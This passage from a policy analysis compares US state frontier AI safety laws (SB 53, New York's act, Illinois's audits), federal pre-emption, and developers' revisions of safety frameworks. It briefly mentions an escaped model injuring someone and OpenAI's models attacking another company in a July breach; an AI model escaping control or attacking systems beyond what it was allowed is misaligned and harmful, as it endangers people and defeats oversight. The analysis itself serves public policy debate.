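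Even companies in the higher tiers would have a period with few rules. Section 9 has no starting date, so it would apply immediately, but most of the federal duties would begin later.

| Duty | When state rules would stop | When the federal duty would start |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| Report incidents within 72 hours | 1 March 2027 | When the Commerce Department opens a reporting channel, due by 28 August 2027 |
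| Annual audit | Before Illinois's first audit | 1 March 2028 |
| Assessment of whether safeguards are adequate | No state requires this | A year after the department licenses a verifier with room for clients |

If an escaped model injured someone in April 2027, neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act would require the developer to report it unless the incident still threatened lives. In that case, the developer would have to tell the police. Congress could prevent this gap by adding one sentence that delays pre-emption until the federal duties begin.

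Section 9 could remove more protection than any of the amendments in California or New York did. When California's legislators deleted audits from SB 53 in September 2025, the change affected only that state, and Illinois legislators took up the idea of audits eight months later. Section 9 would have prevented Illinois and every other state from doing so. It has no expiry date, and nothing in the text would restore the state duties if a court struck down the federal audit or the Commerce Department never licensed a verifier.

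A state could apparently still ban the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, as New York's legislature tried to do in 2025, because a ban falls outside the three areas of disclosure, auditing and reporting. But the state could not make the developer reveal the test results that would show whether the ban applied. SB 27's cap on research might also survive, but the monthly reports that officials need to enforce it would not. The Great American AI Act's broader wording would suspend the ban and the cap too, though only for three years.

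The revised FRONTIER Act seems to have dropped this approach, since Hashim, Irwin and Ford found in early December that the bill would not pre-empt stronger state laws. People could still disagree about which law is stronger, for example if a state demanded faster reports about fewer kinds of incident.

### One national standard, or many state ones?

The sponsors of the federal bills have a good case for national rules. A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so the strictest large state can end up setting policy for people who cannot vote there. The federal government has intelligence agencies that could help it judge a threat, and the Commerce Department could suspend a model nationwide with one order. Some developers also want national rules. Newsweek reported that Microsoft published a white paper calling for legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities and graduated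 safeguards on automated AI research.

The main argument for state action is that Congress has not acted. Axios' *Scoop* noted that no federal law defines an AI incident or assigns responsibility for investigating one. It also reported that the White House's confidential framework for advanced models has no process for companies to report incidents publicly. One of its sources said the framework relied on developers to know when they were making a frontier model. States have moved faster, and Mowshowitz thinks it is "no longer credible" to tell California to wait for a federal bill. Bonta called continued state leadership "critical".

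States can also avoid repeating each other's mistakes. Legislators in Illinois could see that California's law didn't require an audit, and legislators in New York could see that its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents was long. A single national law would have the same weaknesses in every state until Congress amended it.

The arguments for national rules support a federal minimum more than a ban on stricter state rules. Most of the duties in the current state laws can coexist with little trouble. If California requires an incident report within 24 hours and New York requires one within 72, a developer can satisfy both by sending the same report to each state within 24 hours.

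SB 27 is harder to defend on this ground. If California limited a company to using 30% of its computing power for research, and New York required at least half to go to safety, the company could comply with both only by shrinking its service to customers. Two emergency offices might also disagree about whether a model was safe to switch back on. Such orders need one authority with the final say, and California is proposing to act as if it were that authority until Congress creates one.

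## Was a narrower law worth accepting?

Encode and the Secure AI Project, two of the groups sponsoring AB 1 and SB 27, also sponsored SB 53. In 2025 they accepted SB 53 without compulsory outside checks or a power to stop a dangerous model, and 14 months later they asked for both. Whether accepting it was worthwhile depends on what SB 53 achieves by itself and whether it makes a stronger law more likely.

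### What people think of the enacted laws

Many safety advocates see the state laws as a base to build on. The Center for AI Safety's political arm had sponsored SB 1047. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to that bill, but noted that SB 53 would make California the first state to regulate catastrophic risk. Ziosi and her co-authors call SB 53 a "critical first step" and write that it should not be the last.

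Others think the laws mostly offer reassurance. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. It argues that adequate regulation would require proof of what a developer can do and checks that the developer complies, whereas SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intent". Two months after Newsom signed the law, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, complained that American AI companies were still "less regulated than restaurants", Carrier Management (2025) reported. The comparison is fair in one respect, since a health inspector can close a kitchen but no official can use any of the three state laws to take a model off the market. Newsom had warned that SB 1047, which he vetoed, might create a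 false sense of security, and that criticism applies at least as well to SB 53.

Most developers that support transparency rules already publish frameworks, which gives them an obvious reason to prefer such rules to bans. Anthropic backed SB 53 before it passed, and OpenAI came to support it after Newsom had signed it. Trade associations remain much less friendly to state rules. Two weeks after the signing, CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) recalled that Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 as too broad and "not appropriately risk based". The association had made a similar criticism of SB 53. Some free-market researchers also dislike state rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaces a "costly,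 confusing, and self-defeating" patchwork. That objection is weak against three laws with nearly identical definitions, though it would be stronger if AB 1 and SB 27 passed.

Critics of the large developers suspect them of favouring rules that burden their rivals. Darren Kimura's warning about a regulatory "moat" concerned OpenAI's August proposal for compulsory monitoring, which could be expensive for a start-up. The warning applies much less to the enacted laws, because a developer with under $500 million in revenue has only the baseline duties. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the French developer Mistral raised a related worry about a handful of companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else. Disclosure laws should reduce that danger by making those companies publish how they decide.

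In *Regulating the Frontier*, a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, Bailey (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. This is a good argument against writing a particular safety test into a statute, because the test could be obsolete within a year. It is a weaker argument against a general duty of care like the one in SB 1047, because "reasonable care" would have become more demanding as developers learned better precautions, without any change to the text.

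### How much a weak law has to achieve

A hypothetical calculation shows where advocates of gradual progress and their critics disagree. Suppose a strong law would prevent 10 units of harm a year and a weak one 3. Advocates who reject the weak law have a 30% chance of getting the strong one, so rejecting it would prevent 0.3 × 10 = 3 units a year on average. If accepting the weak law cuts that chance to 20%, accepting it would prevent 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4 units. Advocates should then accept the weak law, even though doing so makes the strong one less likely.

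If the weak law prevents only half a unit, accepting it is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.4, and advocates should hold out. A law that has no effect of its own is worth accepting only if it makes a better law more likely.

The dispute depends on three testable claims: that legislators later strengthen a weak law, that a weak law sets the upper limit for laws modeled on it, and that disclosure changes what developers do. The evidence covers only fifteen months, from September 2025 to December 2026, but it makes some versions of these claims look more plausible than others.

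### Do legislators strengthen weak laws?

None of the three states has yet strengthened its law. California's legislature ended its 2026 session without making the change to SB 53 that OpenAI requested, and AB 1 is still a bill. New York rewrote its act after the governor signed it, but mostly to weaken it.

The claim is stronger if it means that each state can improve on the last. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had wanted an audit like Illinois's in both earlier laws and failed to get it. It also reports that after those laws passed, advocates seemed ready to "take a year off" and focus on implementing California's law. A partial victory can leave advocates with less energy to pursue a better law, although that evidently didn't happen here.

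The events of 2026 are a strong rival explanation. In April Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine state, international and industry frameworks, this led even the Trump administration to consider government review of models before release. The administration settled for a voluntary scheme in June. It had no weak transparency law to build on, so alarm about a new model can apparently prompt a government to act without one. Illinois took up its bill a month after the Mythos announcement, and the Hugging Face breach followed in July. Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer who discussed California's new bills with Newsweek, attributed the change in mood to such incidents and to falling public trust in AI.

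Ziosi and her co-authors expect SB 53 to help by producing evidence for later policy. So far, the evidence that has influenced legislators has come from other sources. The public learned about the breach from Hugging Face, OpenAI's announcement and the outside researchers OpenAI gave access to. The first official summaries under SB 53 are not due until January 2027.

SB 53 did help by giving legislators a flawed law to amend. When a state official testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold", they had a specific definition to fix and a statute to put the correction in. AB 1 is written as a revision of SB 53. Its sponsors might have drafted something similar after the summer of 2026 without SB 53, but they would have had to start from nothing.

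### Did California's law become the ceiling?

New York is the best evidence that California's narrower law influenced other states. Its legislators had passed a ban on dangerous deployment, but the governor replaced it with California's weaker text. All three states now have the same list of harms and the same $1 million maximum for a first violation. CSIS found that the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York omit SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down fully. It concluded that the heaviest approaches had failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" had become law.

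Other states have gone further than California's law on incident reporting and outside checks. New York set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, and Illinois added audits. According to CSIS, a pending bill in Michigan would also require audits, while one in Massachusetts would only require developers to disclose whether they had used an outside assessor.

Other states faced political pressure to copy California closely. In October 2025 MultiState predicted that New York might align its bill with SB 53, which would help answer complaints about a patchwork of state laws. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues that SB 53 in effect sets a national standard, because companies are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states. By the same reasoning, a single stricter state could raise that standard nationwide. For example, an auditor hired to satisfy Illinois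 may find a problem that also affects people in Texas.

But SB 53 may not have caused the similarities. By July 2025, before SB 53 passed, state bills had already moved from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers had also voluntarily committed to publishing safety frameworks. The limit on state laws may therefore have been what governors would sign after Newsom's veto, or what large developers would tolerate. Without California's text to borrow, Governor Hochul might have vetoed the New York bill instead of signing the stronger version.

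### Has disclosure changed what developers do?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline from the month before SB 53 took effect. The researchers scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. A company that adopted the best practices found among its peers would have scored 54%, so impossible criteria cannot fully explain the low scores. Stelling and colleagues thought the frameworks were more useful to the companies than to outsiders trying to hold them to account.

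*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. Zhu collected every available version of the frameworks of the twelve developers that published one and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. He recorded whether each material change made a commitment stronger or weaker, and whether readers could have learned of it from the company's own account of the revision. The table totals his counts for revisions before and after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

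| Changes to frameworks | Six revisions before | Six revisions after |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 113 | 117 |
| Commitments strengthened | 32 | 45 |
| New commitments | 52 | 121 |
| Weakened, removed or moved, as a share of changes to existing commitments | 78% | 72% |
| Changes that the company's own account did not clearly identify | 60% | 67% |

The last row leaves out xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which published no account of its four revisions.

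A few companies heavily influence the totals in the table, which show developers promising more after SB 53 took effect, still loosening old promises, and explaining the changes no better. Meta accounts for 57 of the 121 new commitments, and one revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy accounts for 56 of the 117 in the first row. Without Anthropic's two revisions, the share in the fourth row falls from 75% before SB 53 took effect (66 of 88 changes) to 60% after it (61 of 102), a much bigger improvement than the table shows. Zhu draws no causal conclusion. He relied on AI models for the first coding and the reliability checks, and no other person coded the changes independently.

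A company can weaken its voluntary policy without weakening its legal commitments. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and by July 2026 it had issued four versions. When it revised its older voluntary policy, it moved some commitments on security audits into the framework, but Zhu found that it never connected the two in its explanation. Anthropic has since withdrawn the framework's first three versions, so outsiders can't check its list of changes against them.

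The requirement to justify changes looks less effective. SB 53 requires developers to explain why they modified their frameworks, but not to list what they changed. Google DeepMind once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of dangerous acceleration. It later removed the number and referred only to "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. That revision came before SB 53 took effect, but a developer could still make a similar one under the law by giving a general justification. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. This would add little burden and make weakened commitments much harder to hide.

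xAI's revision in June 2026 made 44 material changes by Zhu's definition. If that document is the framework the company publishes under SB 53, and the changes were material in the legal sense, the law required a public justification.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence collected until 3 June, found a similar mixture. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but the reviewers said these had "weak teeth". All but xAI had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause development near a danger threshold, in some cases because competitors might not pause. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for tough action and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Still, Zhu's comparison of the texts also shows that Anthropic removed its unilateral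 commitment to pause.

The frameworks may have become fuller for reasons other than SB 53. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that several developers added sections on manipulation, misalignment and self-replicating models in 2025, before SB 53 applied to anyone. Most leading developers also signed the European Code of Practice, whose commitments go further than SB 53's requirements. Voluntary disclosure beyond the frameworks does not seem to have grown much. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies took part in the institute's survey for the first time in the winter 2025 edition. Five of nine companies completed it the following summer.

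All of this concerns documents. An accident, the July breach, prompted the clearest change in a developer's conduct in 2026. OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, The Next Web reported. There is no sign that SB 53 required the pause.

### Why did OpenAI change its mind?

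OpenAI has changed its position more than once. According to CSIS, in 2023 it advocated licences for powerful models, which would have been stricter than anything the states have enacted. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and withheld support from SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. It then endorsed the New York and Illinois laws. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, recounts that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation on 2 June 2026, a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI. In August it asked California to toughen SB 53.

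If OpenAI was sincere, the explanation is that the danger became harder to dismiss. That fits the August request well, because OpenAI's own models had just attacked another company. It fits the Illinois endorsement less well, because that came about two months before the attack, though after Mythos had shown how quickly hacking ability was improving. Nathan Calvin, who remembers how OpenAI behaved during the fight over SB 53, found its claim to have supported the law "a little funny". He still welcomed the August request, because policymakers are often surprised that a model can be dangerous before release.

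OpenAI uses the phrase "reverse federalism" for states adopting compatible rules that eventually become a national standard. The self-interested explanation is that a company expecting regulation anyway has good reason to promote the version it already complies with. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested another benefit, that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, noted that less than a year earlier some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws.

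The two explanations predict different behaviour only when a rule would place a new burden on OpenAI. Endorsing an audit of its own framework required little of the company, and by August it was already paying for better security. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, has since called for a national law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development. Such a law could be burdensome, but so far his proposal is a general statement and not a bill. It would be more revealing to see whether OpenAI supports AB 1's power to suspend its models, or opposes a federal law that would displace stronger state rules.

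OpenAI's motive matters less to legislators than how long its support lasts. If OpenAI changed its position because it learned from SB 53 that disclosure was bearable, that would be evidence for gradual legislation, but its support might not extend to rules that stop a release.

### Was there a better bargain?

California probably could not have passed a much better law. Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill and would remain governor until January 2027, so holding out for a ban on dangerous releases would most likely have meant more than a year with no law. SB 53 would therefore have been worth accepting even if disclosure did only a little good. Giving up the audits is harder to defend, because Illinois enacted them eight months later by large majorities and with OpenAI's endorsement, although Mythos had changed the politics by then.

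Narrowing the law did little to reduce opposition. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reported that SB 53 immediately became "a top target in Washington", even though it had none of the liability that companies had feared in SB 1047.

New York's legislators had more to lose, because both houses had already passed the stronger text. By refusing to treat California's wording as the governor's final offer, they won several provisions that SB 53 lacks. She could still have vetoed the bill, so they might not have been able to keep the ban. But she accepted more than she first offered, and advocates who treat every weak draft as the only law they can get will sometimes settle for too little.
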